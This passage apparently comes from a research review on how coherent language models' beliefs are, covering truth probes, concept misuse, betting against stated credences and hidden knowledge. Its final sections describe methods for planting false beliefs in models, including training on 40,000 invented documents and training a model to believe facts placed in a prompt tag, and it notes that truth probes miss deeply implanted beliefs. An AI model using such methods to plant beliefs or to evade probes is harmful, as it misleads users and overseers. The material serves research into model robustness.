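*Effects on the Llama 2 models, from Marks and Tegmark. "Difference of averages" subtracts the average activation of the false statements (or unlikely text) from that of the true ones (or likely text).*

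These directions came from statements about cities but still changed the model's judgments of statements about Spanish vocabulary, which is good evidence that the model uses a shared representation for both. The first two kinds of probe classified the vocabulary statements about equally well but differed greatly in their effect on the 13-billion-parameter model, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses the information the probe detects. The effect of model size also depended on the method, since trained weights worked much better on the larger model while the difference of averages worked about equally well on both.

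The last row weakens the conclusion because a direction taken from text with no truth value also had a large effect, perhaps because truth and probability coincide so closely for the vocabulary statements. The test shows only that the model uses the direction when asked to label a statement. Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion requires the representation to guide other output too.

One direction may not work for every kind of statement. Poulis and colleagues varied how much work it takes to judge a sentence, using four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A probe trained on whether exactly two of two listed cities are in France had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Probes trained on sums with one operation did worse on sums with two, and worse still on sums with three. Lists of more than two cities require counting, and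 the probe may fail on them because a small model has not worked out the answer by the full stop, so there is no belief yet to read.

Asking the model to judge a statement helped probes transfer in some cases. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred poorly to simple facts until Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence, which raised the AUROC to 0.96. For simple facts, the truth direction with the question was nearly at right angles to the one without it. Probes still failed on counting. Poulis and colleagues report that Junteng Liu and colleagues improved transfer by training one probe on more than 40 varied datasets.

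Some probes do carry over to practical tasks. Bao and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements and used it to filter the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's answers to trivia questions. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, compared with 55% of all the answers. These figures imply that it rejected only about 35% of the wrong answers, along with about 7% of the right ones.

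Finally, apparent coherence can come from the probe. Burns and colleagues train their probe to be coherent, but the problem also affects the stability study by Dies and colleagues. The rules they used to test coherence follow from the same truth table that supplied the labels for "Given x, B", so a probe that learned its labels perfectly would pass the test. A simpler probe, based on differences of averages, gave less coherent probabilities for the same models. Running the whole procedure on a network with random parameters would show how much coherence the probes produce by themselves.

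A fairer test checks relations that the probe wasn't trained on. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements and their negations, then tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". On every topic, the probes ranked true combinations above false ones more often than chance, though they did worse with "or" on three of the topics. Because the training included no combined statements, the model's activations must reflect something about how the truth of the parts determines the truth of the whole. This result is for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and repeating the test across model sizes would show whether this kind of coherence grows with scale.

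## Where words, actions and internal representations disagree

Most studies of coherence measure a model's beliefs in one way, such as through its answers, its decisions or its activations. Measuring the same belief in two ways is a harder test, because each measure can look coherent by itself while the two conflict. A model's answers may be right and agree with one another without a consistent internal representation behind them, as with the network that predicted orbits without finding Newton's law. A model's activations can also represent facts more accurately or consistently than its answers do.

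### Correct definitions, wrong uses

A person who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams work on people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a few well-chosen questions will expose them. If language models misunderstand concepts in other ways, they can pass the same exam without understanding. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that broke it, and then recognised that the verse did not rhyme.

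Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. For each concept it had defined correctly, a model then judged whether examples fitted the concept, wrote examples and edited them. The failure rate is the share of these tasks that the model got wrong, doubled for yes/no judgements so that guessing scores 1.

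In a second test, each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged which it was in a separate conversation. The self-judging score is twice the share of cases in which the judgement contradicted what the text was meant to be.

| Model | Judging examples (doubled) | Writing examples | Editing examples | Self-judging (doubled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
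| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| o1-mini | – | – | – | 0.16 |
| o3-mini | – | – | – | 0.03 |

*Results from Mancoridis and colleagues. Lower is better.*

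The doubling makes some scores look worse than they are. The average of 0.55 for judging examples means that models misjudged about 27% of them, which is still a high rate for concepts they had just defined.

The last column shows that being wrong and contradicting oneself are different problems. Qwen2-VL was the worst model at using concepts but rarely contradicted itself, which suggests that its misunderstandings were fairly consistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the best examples but then disagreed with about 30% of its own work. A test of accuracy would therefore rank these models differently from a test of self-contradiction.

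Mancoridis and colleagues also ran an automatic version of their test on ordinary exam questions. When a model answered a question correctly, it wrote related questions, answered them and graded its answers. Claude, for example, correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then graded the answer as wrong. On average, about 31% of the grades were not the expected ones. Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on misunderstanding, because it misses cases where a model accepts its own wrong answer. But a single error on a family-tree question is weak evidence that a model misunderstands cousins.

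The paper considers two objections to its main benchmark. The first is that defining a concept correctly may be too easy an entry test. When models also had to make several correct judgements to qualify, performance on further questions was only modestly better. But the standard was strict, since a concept counted as understood only if the model got ten more questions right. A model that is right 90% of the time would do that for only 35% of concepts (0.9¹⁰). The second objection is that people might fail the same tasks. The paper responds with examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make, which is less convincing than scores from human test-takers would be.

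The study doesn't compare models of different sizes within any family, so it can't show whether scale closes the gap between defining concepts and using them. DeepSeek's two models have the same number of parameters, and the reasoning model contradicted itself less often but was worse at editing.

### Confidence and bets

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared what models believed about future events with how they bet on them. They took 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all opened after the models' training data ended, and measured each model's credence from token probabilities and from stated confidence. Then they showed each model the market's probability and asked it to bet part of $100.

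One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027, which the market put at 45.4%. Suppose a model's credence is 35%. It should bet on "no", which costs 54.6 cents per dollar of payout and is worth 65 cents by the model's own estimate. If it wants to maximise the logarithm of its wealth, the right share to stake is

stake = (credence in "no" − price of "no") / (1 − price of "no") = (0.65 − 0.546) / 0.454 = 0.23

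or about $23. A bet of any size on "yes" would contradict its credence.

The models' bets were consistent with one another but often conflicted with their measured beliefs. No model bet on the side its credence favoured more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. When Pal and colleagues changed the goal from maximising the logarithm of wealth to maximising expected wealth, the directions of a model's bets under the two goals had a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90.

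Failure to understand betting doesn't explain this for the stronger models. When offered bets on a fair coin at unfair odds, GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models staked exactly the right amount, and every model except Gemma 2 chose the right side each time. Learning the market's price can't justify a wrong-way bet either, because it might reasonably raise a credence of 35% towards the market's 45.4%, but not past it.

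Other features of the design may have inflated the mismatch. If a model's credence is close to the market price, a little noise can change which side of the bet is right. The betting prompt also let the model reason and form a new estimate, whereas the token-probability measure allowed only a single letter. And the prompt that Pal and colleagues print contains one worked example, a bet on "yes". A model that relied on the example would bet consistently whatever it believed. The coin test doesn't rule this out, because its prompt had an example for each side. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, by contrast, the strongest models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions well.

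In another test, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether they defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones. They sorted each model's answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the share it kept in each group. A score of 1 means this share rises steadily with confidence, and −1 means it falls steadily. When they measured confidence by token probabilities, the average scores over four sets of questions were 0.84 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama scored −0.89 on obscure facts, so it generally gave up confident answers more often than doubtful ones. Its average was 0.59 when they measured confidence by how often it gave the same answer in 100 attempts, so part of the inconsistency came from the measure.

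In a third test, models used part of a patient's record to estimate the probability that the patient had diabetes, then revised the estimate after seeing the rest. The revised estimate typically differed from what Bayes' theorem required by about 24 percentage points for Llama, the most consistent model, and 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It generally predicted the diagnosis less well than the first estimate.

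Pal and colleagues then checked whether better models behaved more consistently.

| Behaviour | Correlation with calibration | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Updating on a patient's record | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Betting in line with token probabilities, expected wealth | −0.46 | 0.54 |
| Betting in line with token probabilities, log wealth | −0.25 | 0.64 |
| Betting in line with stated confidence, expected wealth | 0.25 | 0.11 |
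| Betting in line with stated confidence, log wealth | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Defending confident answers, token probabilities | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Defending confident answers, repeated attempts | 0.45 | 0.55 |

*Rank correlations from Pal and colleagues. A positive number means that better models were more consistent.*

Only the result in the first row is reliable. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be unlikely by chance, so the betting results are compatible with no relation. Good calibration on a test is therefore little help in predicting whether a model will act on its confidence.

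This study has no controlled comparison of sizes either, only two pairs of sibling models from OpenAI and Google, whose sizes are undisclosed. In both pairs, the smaller model's confidence was a slightly better guide to whether it would defend an answer, but the larger model was better at keeping right answers and dropping wrong ones. Excluding the easy mathematics set, where the best models made very few mistakes, GPT-4o kept right answers 19 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 8 for GPT-4o-mini. The gap was 18 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10 for Flash. A larger model may respond to challenges more sensibly even if its measured confidence predicts its responses no better.

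### Answers a model can rank but doesn't give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for the opposite case, in which a model holds facts that its answers don't show. For each question, they measured knowledge as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher, which is much like an AUROC.

A model's answers can be scored from its output, using either the probability of generating the answer or the probability of "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. They can also be scored by a probe on the model's activations. If the probe ranks answers better than any output score does, the model is said to have hidden knowledge.

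Google's Gemma 2, for example, was asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Two of the six candidate answers were right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking answers by the probability of generating them put the right answer first in three pairs. Asking the model to verify each answer did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

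They repeated this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 1,000 times. If the right answer never came up, the researchers added it to the candidates. The probe beat the best output score by 40% on average. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced the right answer in any of its 1,000 attempts.

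This limits how much repeated attempts can improve accuracy. The models' most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 raised this to 23.7%, and it would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates. Hadas Orgad, a co-author, and other colleagues had found early signs of this in 2024, when they used a probe to choose among 30 of a model's answers.

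The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled questions about the same four relations and the output scores had no such training. Some of the gap may come from things the probe learned in training, such as which record labels are plausible. But the gap differed between models that had the same treatment. It was 57% for Gemma 2 and 14% for Llama 3, mostly because Llama was good at verifying answers when asked.

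Gekhman and colleagues did not test larger models, because generating 1,000 answers to every question took a lot of compute. A larger model might narrow the gap by recalling more of what it stores, or widen it by storing obscure facts faster than it learns to retrieve them.

### Contradictions in a story

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel and colleagues, EACL 2026) reports that a model's activations distinguished coherent stories from incoherent ones better than its own ratings did. The study used 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from psychologists' research on reading. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger in both stories, but in one she has never worried about her diet and in the other she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years.

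They trained one probe on the activations at the end of the critical sentence to tell the versions apart, and another on the activations at the end of the story. They also asked each model to rate the story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variations of the prompt.

| Model | Probe at the critical sentence | Probe at the end | Sorting by the model's ratings | Average rating, coherent / incoherent |
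|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 85% | 67% | 59% | 6.26 / 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 94% | 82% | 77% | 6.47 / 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 80% | 68% | 72% | 6.63 / 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 96% | 82% | 71% | 6.21 / 5.53 |

*Accuracy in separating the two versions, from de Langis and colleagues.*

The first column suggests a wide gap between what the models represent and what they report, but much of it comes from where the researchers applied the probe. They chose the sentence for that probe, while the model had to find the contradiction in the whole story. At the end of the story, where the model gives its rating, the probe was between 4 points worse and 11 points better than the ratings. The first probe is still relevant, because the model might retrieve the earlier activations when it answers.

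This is also one of the few comparisons in which size varies within a model family. The probes improved with size in both families. Llama's ratings became much better at separating coherent from incoherent stories, but Qwen's became no better, although the larger Qwen gave incoherent stories clearly lower ratings. With 25 pairs of stories, differences of a few points mean little.

A further test weakens the idea that the models recognised the contradictions and failed to report them. De Langis and colleagues added versions with an explanation, such as that Mary's friend had confused her with somebody else, which makes the cheeseburger surprising but not contradictory. Chance is 50%, and probes separated these from the contradictory stories only 58% of the time in the smaller Llama and 64% in the larger, and 44% and 62% in the two Qwen models. The probes had probably been detecting mostly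 surprise. The larger models did a little better, as one would expect if scale helped.

The models were also more sensitive to events that clash with a setting, such as rain in the desert, than to characters who act against their established traits. People read both kinds of critical sentence at about the same speed. A model can learn from its training data that deserts are dry, but it can learn that Mary is a vegetarian only from the story.

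### Facts planted by training

When researchers plant a false belief in a model, they know it is wrong, so any coherence that develops around it can't come from accuracy. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared a persuasive prompt, a direct edit to the model's parameters, and training on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true.

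They measured how deeply the model held each belief in three ways. They tested generality with tasks that depend on the fact without mentioning it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven, and should allow for hotter ovens when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested robustness by telling the model that it had been trained on something false, or by having another model argue against the belief over four turns. They examined internal representations with truth probes.

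Prompted models used the false facts in tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. Editing the parameters produced beliefs that didn't carry over to related tasks. Training on documents worked best both for carrying beliefs over to tasks and for keeping them under challenge, but was less reliable for absurd claims. The model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, then correctly called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. Its answers to each kind of question looked settled but came from conflicting beliefs.

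A truth probe did not distinguish deep beliefs from shallow ones. After either prompting or document training, it mostly classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false, even though the prompted model gave up its claims under pressure and the trained model kept them. Slocum and colleagues then trained probes on a smaller Llama specifically to detect planted falsehoods. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. They may also have learned the style of the invented documents, which used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do.

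With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, making them more varied hardly changed the answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved the use of the fact in indirect ones. This matches the results from Manhattan and Othello, where varied data produced more coherent models. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, invented ones or none at all left the beliefs about equally strong. Depth of belief depended much more on consistent repetition than on who made the claim, which is a poor sign for whether beliefs track the truth.

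Slocum and colleagues planted six false facts in Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models believed them at least as strongly as smaller ones. On open questions, belief was near the maximum at most sizes, and it rose with size when the model had to choose between the true and false versions. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from the same number of documents. Slocum and colleagues also developed their method for planting facts on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which may favour large models. Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters held its planted beliefs about as firmly when it reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens as when it reasoned briefly.

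### False facts in the prompt

Training a model to believe false facts takes a separate run for each fact, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to build one model that would believe anything placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in the tag before each document, and tested it on facts it hadn't seen. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source, either in the answer or in its reasoning.

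In Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, the belief rate on simple questions rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. When the user pushed back, these beliefs were weaker than those from training on a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger also checked the activations with a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's middle-layer activations into the words they make more likely. They counted words such as "false" and "incorrect". These words surfaced often when the original model dealt with a false fact, but in the trained model they surfaced about as rarely for false facts as for true ones.

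Using reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on a fact without citing the prompt raised the measured belief rate again. This is weak evidence of deeper belief, because the training rewarded almost exactly what the measure counts. A model could learn to stop citing the prompt without believing the fact any more than before.

After the document training, Qwen3.6, with 27 billion parameters, acted on the false facts in about 90% of its answers, but it did so without citing the prompt in no more than 20%. Most of its apparent belief was following the tag. Checking only whether the answers agreed with the fact would have made it seem to believe the false facts about as strongly as the 8-billion-parameter model.

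These two models belong to different generations, so the contrast can't be attributed to size, and Sutradhar and Roger leave the effect of scale to future work. They suspect that belief will be harder to install in more capable models, because these have firmer prior knowledge and are better able to notice conflicts with it. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest the opposite for facts learned in training. Both can be true, because a model can cite or doubt the visible source of a fact in its prompt but has no such source for a fact absorbed from 40,000 documents.
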